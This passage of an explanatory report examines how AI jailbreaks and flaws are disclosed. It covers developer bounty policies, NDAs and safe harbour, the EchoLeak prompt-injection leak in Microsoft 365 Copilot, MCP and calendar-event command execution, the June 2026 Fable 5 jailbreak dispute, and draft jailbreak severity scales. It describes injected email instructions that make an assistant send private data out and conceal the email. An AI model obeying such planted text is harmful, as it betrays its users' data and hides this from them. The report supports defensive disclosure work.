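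| Anthropic, security (2026 rules) | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Researchers may report similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services |
| Anthropic, biology (2026 terms) | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent |

Anthropic's two sets of terms differ on whether researchers can freely warn other companies. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated February 2025, asks researchers to send a separate report to every AI company that a security vulnerability affects. A jailbreak is more likely than a misconfigured server to affect several companies at once, as the two jailbreaks that CERT/CC published in 2025 did. But a researcher who found one like them through Anthropic's biology programme would need Anthropic's permission to warn anyone else.

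The biology terms also favour Anthropic, which may use, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely, while participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they took part. For security research, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but its rules set no date by which it must give written confirmation. They refer researchers to the general disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the bounty.

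### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and other content problems from their disclosure programmes, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They describe OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

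All three excluded companies still want reports of conventional security problems, such as access to another user's account. Google also accepts reports of ways to extract a model, because the model's design and weights are valuable intellectual property. SpaceXAI's bounty programme directs people with reports of model problems to a safety email address.

In the policies that *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* covers, Google defended its position by saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to mitigate fully. It has also said that content problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers people to report them through the tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the need for long-term work because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

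They also tried Google's tools, which let a user give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a legal form that comes with no promise of action. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works, and users get no acknowledgement after a thumbs-down. Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, its staff would still need to know which methods work. The argument about the user's own session is reasonable for rude or silly output, but it fails when the output helps the user hurt someone else.

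### NDAs, severity and unanswered reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaint is that NDAs have replaced the temporary embargo. Under the biology bounties, researchers may never be allowed to publish. Those who refuse the terms can post the jailbreak on social media, where criminals can copy it, or send it to an inbox with no promise of anything in return. Anthropic publishes an address for jailbreak reports, so their claim that there is nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak outside the bounties is too strong. However, publishing an address does not commit Anthropic to reply, set a date for publication or protect the sender from legal action.

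Their second complaint is that each developer grades the severity of jailbreaks itself, often by unpublished criteria, and has a reason to grade low because it advertises how well its models resist attack. Gleave's organisation has good contacts at several developers, yet finds that they contest severity and set their own timetables for updating safeguards. Anthropic judges biology submissions by an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". It may well grade fairly, but a rejected participant who has signed the NDA can't show the finding to an outside expert without permission.

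There is less evidence on unanswered reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from answering, because a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. An understaffed safety team could also explain the lack of an answer, and one case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

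Developers have good reason to keep weapons jailbreaks secret. Anyone can copy a working prompt, and the model's answers may themselves be dangerous. The test questions also need protection because they show which knowledge the developer considers most hazardous. Secrecy can make sense even after a fix, because the same prompt may work on another company's model or on a later version of the same model.

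Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. This compromise answers the security concern better than Anthropic's blanket rule. Knowing that a company took four months to fix a universal jailbreak is very useful to customers and regulators but of little use to attackers. If a prompt that one developer has blocked still works on another developer's model, the second developer needs to see it.

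They also want published grading criteria, year-round programmes, appeals to an independent expert and, later, a clearinghouse to handle reports for all developers. Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 already meets some of these requests. It has no NDA and lets researchers tell other affected developers.

### Earlier proposals for AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues had already proposed an independent referee in 2024 as part of coordinated flaw disclosure, a version of CVD that also covers problems such as bias. The process starts with a model card, a document in which the developer states what a system is for (its intent) and which known problems the developer does not plan to fix (its scope). A report is valid if it shows that the system violates its card.

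Suppose the model card for an image generator states that its pictures of doctors will match the demographics of US doctors. A user reports that they don't and submits 200 generated pictures, nearly all of men. The developer first checks whether the pictures support the user's claim, then compares the claim with the card. It can reject the report if the 200 pictures are an unrepresentative sample. The user can then appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the developer's confidential test data without showing it to the user. If the report succeeds, the developer keeps the test and repeats it on later versions in case the flaw returns.

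Under Cattell and colleagues' proposal, the scope of disclosure, like the definition of a flaw, depends largely on what the developer writes. They give the example of a model card stating that the model has no protections and that prompt injection is therefore out of scope. To limit this, they would add to the scope any use that becomes common, even if the developer never intended it. They don't specify how common a use must be, which would matter a great deal for a general chatbot that people use for medical or legal advice.

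*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Shayne Longpre and many colleagues published in 2025, focuses on getting reports to the right people. They recommend standard report forms and rules for testing, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared system for sending a report to every developer it may affect. They also want developers to give good-faith researchers legal protection.

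Developers and researchers have since put parts of both proposals into practice, though not necessarily because of them. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers problems outside conventional security. FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, offers a standard form and passes reports to CERT/CC. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks and invited criticism. Developers and researchers have made less progress on the independent panel. Bounty platforms offer mediation, but Anthropic still keeps the final decision on biology jailbreaks.

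### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans. Researchers need one because testing a model's safeguards usually means breaking the developer's terms of use. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found some form of safe harbour in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of those that did not.

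Under its security bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules in good faith, but it alone decides whether research meets that standard. The promise does not mention account bans. Because it applies to research under a policy that excludes jailbreaks, someone who emails a jailbreak to the address in that policy cannot be sure of protection. Participants in the private biology programme are in a better position, because Anthropic gives them free access to a model for authorised attacks.

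OpenAI's 2024 rules excluded jailbreaks from payment but extended the safe harbour to research on model behaviour. A developer can therefore protect researchers without paying for every report.

An AI developer cannot give researchers permission to test another company's systems. If a researcher tests whether a hidden instruction makes an agent misuse someone's email account, the email provider may object even if the agent's developer does not. OpenAI therefore requires researchers who test an agent's connections to outside tools to follow the tool providers' terms.

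Researchers also use AI models to look for vulnerabilities in other systems, but US states have given that work no specific protection. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbours, examined ten bills from seven states. Four of the bills are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The ten bills create no offences for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model.

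The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks in most cases. Disclose.io infers that this will give developers another reason to refuse ambiguous requests, even from a tester whose client has authorised the work, but notes that developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed. The legal thresholds are also far above ordinary security testing. California's law, for example, covers events with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

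Connecticut comes closest to protecting testers. Its law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner allowed, so an authorised test is not a cyberattack that the developer must plan for. But *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* notes that this is only a definition and does not stop a developer from treating the tester's request as misuse.

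## EchoLeak: a data-leak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

AI companies that reject jailbreak reports tend to accept reports of data leaks such as EchoLeak. This flaw affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. An outsider could email an employee a message containing instructions for Copilot, a technique called prompt injection. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could read the email and send private data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw privately and then published an advisory, much as curl had done with its bug.

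### From report to advisory

Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, and Aim Labs released its own account the same day. The embargo therefore lasted between 131 and 161 days, depending on which day in January Aim Labs reported the flaw. This is well beyond the 90 days many reporters allow.

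Customers were exposed for most of that time without knowing it, but an earlier warning might not have helped them much. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' account, says that as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Customers warned in February could have switched Copilot off, and a bank or a ministry might have done so, but most would probably have had to wait for Microsoft's fix.

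exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's very short advisory, which states that Microsoft has "fully mitigated" the vulnerability, that customers need do nothing, and that nobody has exploited it. The CVE record does not explain how Microsoft established that nobody had exploited the flaw. Customers would have struggled to check this themselves, because the attacker's email could include an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, and the employee would have seen nothing suspicious.

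Ravia's account is much longer and includes wording from the attack. Publishing that wording posed little danger to Copilot's users by then, because the fix had been in place since May. But Ravia also says that other AI applications share the underlying design flaws, and Microsoft's fix did not protect their users. Aim Labs had a commercial reason to describe the problem as widespread, because it was promoting its own protection against such leaks, but independent evidence supports the description.

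Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which is critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is high. According to the scoring data republished by GCVE (2025), both assessors thought that an attacker could easily exploit the flaw over the network, without an account or any action by the victim. Microsoft also judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component to other parts of the system, and that an attacker could make minor changes to data. The database's assessors accepted neither point. Whether the damage spread to other parts of the system is hard to settle for an assistant that can read almost everything its user can, because it is unclear where the assistant ends and the rest of the system begins.

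### Three conditions for a leak

In a blog post, the programmer Willison (2025) attributes leaks of this kind to a combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out.

If an employee asks an assistant for next quarter's sales forecast, the assistant may collect an outsider's email along with other documents that seem relevant, and pass them all to the model with the question. The model cannot reliably distinguish the employee's question from the outsider's instructions in the email. If the model's answer can trigger a request to an outside computer, that request can include part of the forecast.

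Removing any one of the three conditions stops the leak. An assistant that reads only text written inside the company never receives the outsider's instructions. If it has no access to private files, it has no private data to leak, and if it cannot contact outside computers, it cannot send the data out. Customers buy Copilot to read their email and files, so blocking outside contact is usually the least disruptive of the three fixes.

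Aim Labs got past all of Microsoft's existing defences against both the incoming instructions and the outgoing data. Ravia describes a chain of three vulnerabilities that combined prompt injection with more traditional web-security mistakes. Engineers can close a web-security gap in the rules for outgoing requests and test that it stays closed, as they would with any other software, but they can only improve a filter that tries to recognise malicious instructions. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, though this made it less useful.

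### What the CVE record could and could not express

A few years earlier, EchoLeak would probably not have received a CVE number. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a 2019 rule allowed numbers for flaws in cloud services if customers or others had to act. Cloud companies generally did not disclose flaws they had fixed on their own servers. In June 2024, Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would issue numbers for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers had nothing to do, a practice that newly revised CVE rules encouraged. Microsoft also gave customers a way to filter out these entries because it expected some would not want to spend time on them.

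A short notice was enough for most customers because Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers before they heard of it. Curl's users, by contrast, had to install a new version while attackers could read the same advisory. SP 800-216 would probably not require an agency in Microsoft's position to publish at all, but Microsoft did, so customers could at least learn that their data had been at risk.

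The record gives the product, the general type of weakness and the likely damage, and a tag marks the flaw as being in a service that only Microsoft hosts. The version field contains only a dash. The CVE format does allow version details, since CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software projects, with exact version ranges. Organisations that install GitLab themselves can see which version they have, but Copilot customers have no comparable number. The record also leaves out the model Copilot was using at the time, which was OpenAI's GPT-4. Customers did not need this information because Microsoft changed the service for everyone, but a researcher studying whether a newer model resists the same attack would need it.

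The record also doesn't give a success rate. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the malicious email in response to questions on various topics, but doesn't report how often the whole attack worked. The record classes the attack as low in complexity and possible to automate, so it would be dangerous even if it were unreliable.

The chain of three vulnerabilities has only one CVE number, and its one-sentence description does not mention the chain. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued more generally that CVE data should show how vulnerabilities combine when the combination affects the real risk. With such data for EchoLeak, the makers of other assistants would have known which of their own defences to examine, instead of having to learn it from Ravia.

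The most serious omission is whether Microsoft fixed the whole class of flaw or only this route. "Fully mitigated" could mean either, though the product's history suggests the narrower meaning. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak in the same product. A researcher discovered it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Like EchoLeak, it began with a malicious email, but the victim had to click a link. A year after EchoLeak, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another leak, with the same title and the same assurance that users need not act. The description is again one sentence long, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2025 fix was incomplete or someone had found an unrelated weakness.

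Searching the catalogue by type of weakness does not help either. A category for prompt injection has existed since 2024, but a search for it would miss both EchoLeak, which is listed under a broad category for injection flaws, and the 2026 leak, which is listed under command injection. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a team of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. The agents classed about 1.57 per cent of them, roughly 2,000 entries, as relevant to AI, and about two-thirds of those concerned traditional vulnerabilities.

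Other companies may not publish a CVE record for a similar flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might not have seen the theft on its own network. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. Under a policy published that November, OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers. Customers who compare the two companies by CVE count would therefore penalise Microsoft for being more open.

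### Models that people have already downloaded

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, it gives up the kind of control Microsoft had over Copilot. The developer can release a corrected model, but existing copies don't change until their owners replace them.

A hospital might download a model and train it further to summarise referral letters. If a researcher then discovers that text hidden in a letter can make the model reveal other patients' details, the developer can release new weights that resist the attack better. But the developer has no list of everyone who holds a copy, so the hospital may never hear about the new weights. If it does, updating would be much more work than installing curl 8.4.0 was. The hospital would have to repeat its own training on the new model and test the summaries again, because new weights can change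 the model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the flaw.

Downloaded models are easier to deal with than Copilot in one respect, because their files do not change. An advisory can therefore identify the exact release affected, and outsiders can reproduce the flaw. But many security specialists doubt that a model should have a CVE number at all. NVIDIA argues that the model is usually the wrong scope for a CVE, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load it. The CVE Board's AI working group, which had drafted a guide on when to assign CVE numbers to AI flaws, gave the Board a similar view in October 2025 (CVE Board, 2025).

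The argument works well for the hospital because, like the benefits agency, it can stop the leak by limiting which records the application may open, whichever model weights it uses.

The argument is weak for a jailbreak that gets dangerous instructions out of a downloaded model, because the attacker can run the weights without going through an application. Attackers have no reason to install a safer version, and they would learn which one to keep from an advisory that named the vulnerable release. An embargo could still give the developer time to correct its next release and warn companies that host the model for others, but no fix would reach the copies attackers already have.

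### Agents built from several companies' parts

Although Copilot relied on a model from OpenAI, Microsoft could fix the leak in its own software and assign the CVE number itself. It is harder to decide who is responsible when an agent combines a model, a connector and outside tools from different developers.

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created in late 2024 and gave to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. In 2026 OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that attackers could run commands on computers with vulnerable MCP software. The weakness is in the part of MCP that starts a tool on the user's own machine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reported that text a user controls can be run as a system command without any check, and that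 software built with the official kits allows this by default.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected". The Model Context Protocol project's security policy likewise lists intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities, including some that involve this way of starting tools. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that the protocol received no CVE number, while products built on it received at least 14.

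Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. Software that starts programs has to run the command it is given, which is harmless when the command comes from the computer's owner. It becomes dangerous when a product lets a stranger supply the command, and the product's developer is best placed to know whether that can happen. But given the 14 CVE numbers, many developers apparently did not realise they had to check. A safer default in the official kits would have protected products whose developers never thought about the problem.

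Without a CVE number for the shared cause, users depend on separate advisories from each product's developer. If nobody has tested a product, its users get no advisory. The project's policy warns developers who read it, but security teams commonly rely on tools that search for CVE numbers, and those tools would find no entry for the protocol.

The CVE system has no quick way to resolve such disagreements. Daniel Larson of CISA told the July forum that AI tools were finding vulnerabilities in components and abandoned projects where it was unclear who should assign a CVE number. According to CVE Board minutes, organisations that can assign numbers "frequently point at each other". Researchers are testing a shared channel in which one organisation can claim an unassigned case. This should reduce delays when a vulnerability is already public and clearly needs a number, but it won't settle whether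 expected behaviour is a vulnerability.

A second dispute from 2026 is closer to EchoLeak. The security company LayerX found that instructions in a calendar event could lead Claude's desktop extensions, which connect the assistant to other programs, to run code on the user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic took no action because the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". Each part may have worked as its maker intended when the calendar delivered an event, Claude acted on it, and an extension ran a command. Once Anthropic had decided against a fix, publication at least allowed users to disconnect the extensions, while a longer embargo would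 have protected nobody.

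## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak reports of June 2026

In June 2026 a jailbreak report led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model for the first time. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days earlier. Anthropic thought the finding was minor, while officials saw a threat to national security, and they had no agreed way to measure severity. Customers lost access to the model for 18 days. Anthropic then drafted a severity scale and opened a public channel for jailbreak reports.

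### From Amazon's report to the government's order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to secure software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous.

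Amazon belonged to Glasswing and was one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that when Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, the company promptly notified Anthropic, which is how coordinated disclosure normally starts. But on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of other developers' models were also a concern.

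It is unclear whether the government asked for the test. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said officials had requested Amazon's feedback on the new model. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. If officials requested the test, they would have expected to see the results. If Amazon acted alone, the usual practice would have been to give Anthropic some time before informing the government, though coordinated disclosure is a convention and does not forbid someone who finds a vulnerability from telling a government first.

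According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared its report with officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. What they said is not public. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, refers to reports that several other companies had also jailbroken the model. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The other companies may only have been reacting to Amazon's report.

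Accounts of Friday 12 June also differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and mentioned a national security threat without explaining it. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead links the 90-minute deadline to the written order that followed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

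Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5.21 pm. It required the company to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had given it only "verbal evidence".

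Anthropic had some evidence from elsewhere. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and Amodei was able to argue on the day that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic complained that officials had not shown why they considered the finding dangerous. In ordinary disclosure, someone reproduces a flaw before anyone acts on it. SP 800-216 recommends this for federal systems, but it did not cover Fable 5. The government acted about a day after Jassy's call, and no public account appears to describe an official test in between.

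Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The 99 per cent figure applies to that technique and may not hold for a reworded version.

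### How serious was the jailbreak?

On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Describing a method before a fix exists is normally risky, but Fable 5 was going offline, so nobody could use the description against it.

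In its 30 June account, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic still considered this routine defensive work. It had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and in its view the jailbreak had only let through requests within that margin. Yet the list of intended safeguards that Anthropic published soon afterwards includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should refuse. A demonstration for one simple vulnerability may be far from usable in an attack, but it is closer to those activities than Anthropic's first statement suggested.

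Anthropic's strongest evidence is that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration. One of the eight was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report and agreed that the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask, which is what the model was for. Her expert opinion comes from outside both organisations, but Anthropic chose her to read the report and gave it to her.

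Officials relied on the reputation of their source, Amazon, which Sacks called a "highly credible" partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted. Amazon's credibility is a good reason to believe that the bypass worked, which Anthropic never denied, but it does not show how much an attacker would have gained. Officials also considered Mythos more dangerous than any other model on the market, so they had reason to worry about any way around the safeguards on a public version of it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access.

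The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison shows that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but not what the same technique could have produced on harder targets. If the researchers had tried it on an old program with three well-known bugs, for example, eight weaker models would find those bugs too. The test would reveal little about what Fable 5 might do with a heavily defended operating system, where it is more capable than the weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it does not appear to have published tests on more difficult software. Amazon does not appear to have published its report.

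Later evidence concerns the safeguards in general. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. In late July, after Anthropic had installed the new classifier, FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, but not those of GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5. Strong safeguards can still have individual weaknesses. Hayum notes that before the release the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

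The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for acting. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the release. Officials were unhappy that Anthropic had widened access to Mythos, and the company was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection with that dispute. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the jailbreak, but could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

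### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to grade jailbreaks. After restoring access, it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Like CVSS, the scale is meant to provide a shared vocabulary for the severity of flaws. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below.

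An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work and could have severe consequences. The score drops if only an expert could pick out the useful answers.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
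- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines an initial level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the initial level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include an output that is dangerous on its own (such as a previously undiscovered critical vulnerability in popular software), a weakness that will take a long time to fix, or a combination with other open findings.

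The floor only partly counters a developer's incentive to grade its own model low, because the developer still chooses the four scores that determine the floor.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in a logging component that many Java programs use. The example assumes that no other tool could have found it that month, so a jailbroken model that did would have provided a large capability gain. The other three axes would then have counted, and the jailbreak would have been severe. If someone jailbroke a current model and it found Log4Shell in the same way, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

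A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. The level can fall during an embargo without any repair, because other models catch up or because another developer releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. That is reasonable if the scale measures only the extra harm one jailbreak makes possible, but it lets the least careful developer set the baseline for everyone else.

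Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating even though the model has not changed. A technique scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score once it is public. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 either way. The higher rating describes risk fairly, since more attackers can use a public technique. But a developer could cite it as a reason to postpone publication indefinitely, because none of the four axes measures whether the flaw has been fixed.

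On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would be CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. The technique might well score high for ease of weaponisation and discoverability, because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill and many people could think of it. If tests on harder software had revealed even a small capability gain, those scores would have counted and the level could have risen sharply. With the scale, both sides would have known in June which test to run, but they would still have needed the result to set the level.

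### Other ways to grade a jailbreak

Hayum had proposed a different set of axes on 26 June, four days before Anthropic first outlined its own. They form part of a proposal for a standing government process for jailbreak reports. The two sets overlap considerably:

| Question | Anthropic | Hayum |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the output, given what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
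| On how many kinds of request does the jailbreak work? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it still work in long conversations or agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly under diffusion |
| How many people can obtain the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Hayum's depth axis is useful for agents because a jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer is much less dangerous than one that keeps working while an agent spends hours breaking into a network. Anthropic's scale could reflect this difference through capability gain or breadth, but an assessor might overlook it. Universality also extends to other subjects, such as biological weapons, whereas the CJS scale covers only cyberattacks.

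The most helpful difference for disclosure is in diffusion, where Hayum separates publishing a technique from publishing the exact prompt. Anthropic's draft gives any technique that is already public the full discoverability score, even if the researcher withheld the prompt.

Hayum gives no numbers, no zero rule and no formula for combining the axes. This leaves room for judgement, but two assessors could agree on every axis and still recommend different responses, which in Hayum's proposal range from a patch to cutting off public access.

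Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls Anthropic's four axes a solid foundation but objects that they omit where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far worse in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The benefits agency and the museum had the same problem with prompt injection. Because an AI developer cannot know how each customer has connected the model, customers would have to adjust the level themselves, and the article predicts, based on experience with CVSS, that most will not.

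It also questions whether a scale can be credible if the companies it grades maintain it, and suggests moving the work to a neutral body. It prefers OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, which is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. The concern about ownership is still sound, because Anthropic drafted the zero rule within weeks of a dispute in which the rule would have favoured the company.

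Anthropic still describes the CJS scale as an early draft. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has since proposed its own jailbreak rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reports that the Forum's system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria resemble the first three CJS axes, so the leading developers may be converging on a common approach. No government appears to have committed to using either scale yet.

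### Reporting a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic

On 30 June Anthropic also announced a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The programme is much more open than the company's biology bounty. It accepts reports from anyone, requires no NDA and lets researchers warn other developers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it also lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

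Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes, because after the suspension Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle cyber reports. The order of events supports this explanation. There is also a practical reason to treat the subjects differently. A developer can fix a software vulnerability that a jailbroken model reveals, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous after the model's developer has blocked the prompt.

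The cyber programme's main uncertainty is what happens if a researcher and Anthropic cannot agree on a disclosure date. A duty to coordinate could work like an embargo with a preset time limit, or it could let Anthropic delay disclosure by withholding agreement. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and it has promised to begin deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the highest severity.

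Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, let officials test the new safeguards, and take part in the federal clearinghouse that later opened as Gold Eagle. Officials should then hear about a serious jailbreak from the developer, with technical evidence, and not only through a phone call from another company. But the promise does not define "significant", and Anthropic would have judged the Amazon report to be minor. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that the June order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models.

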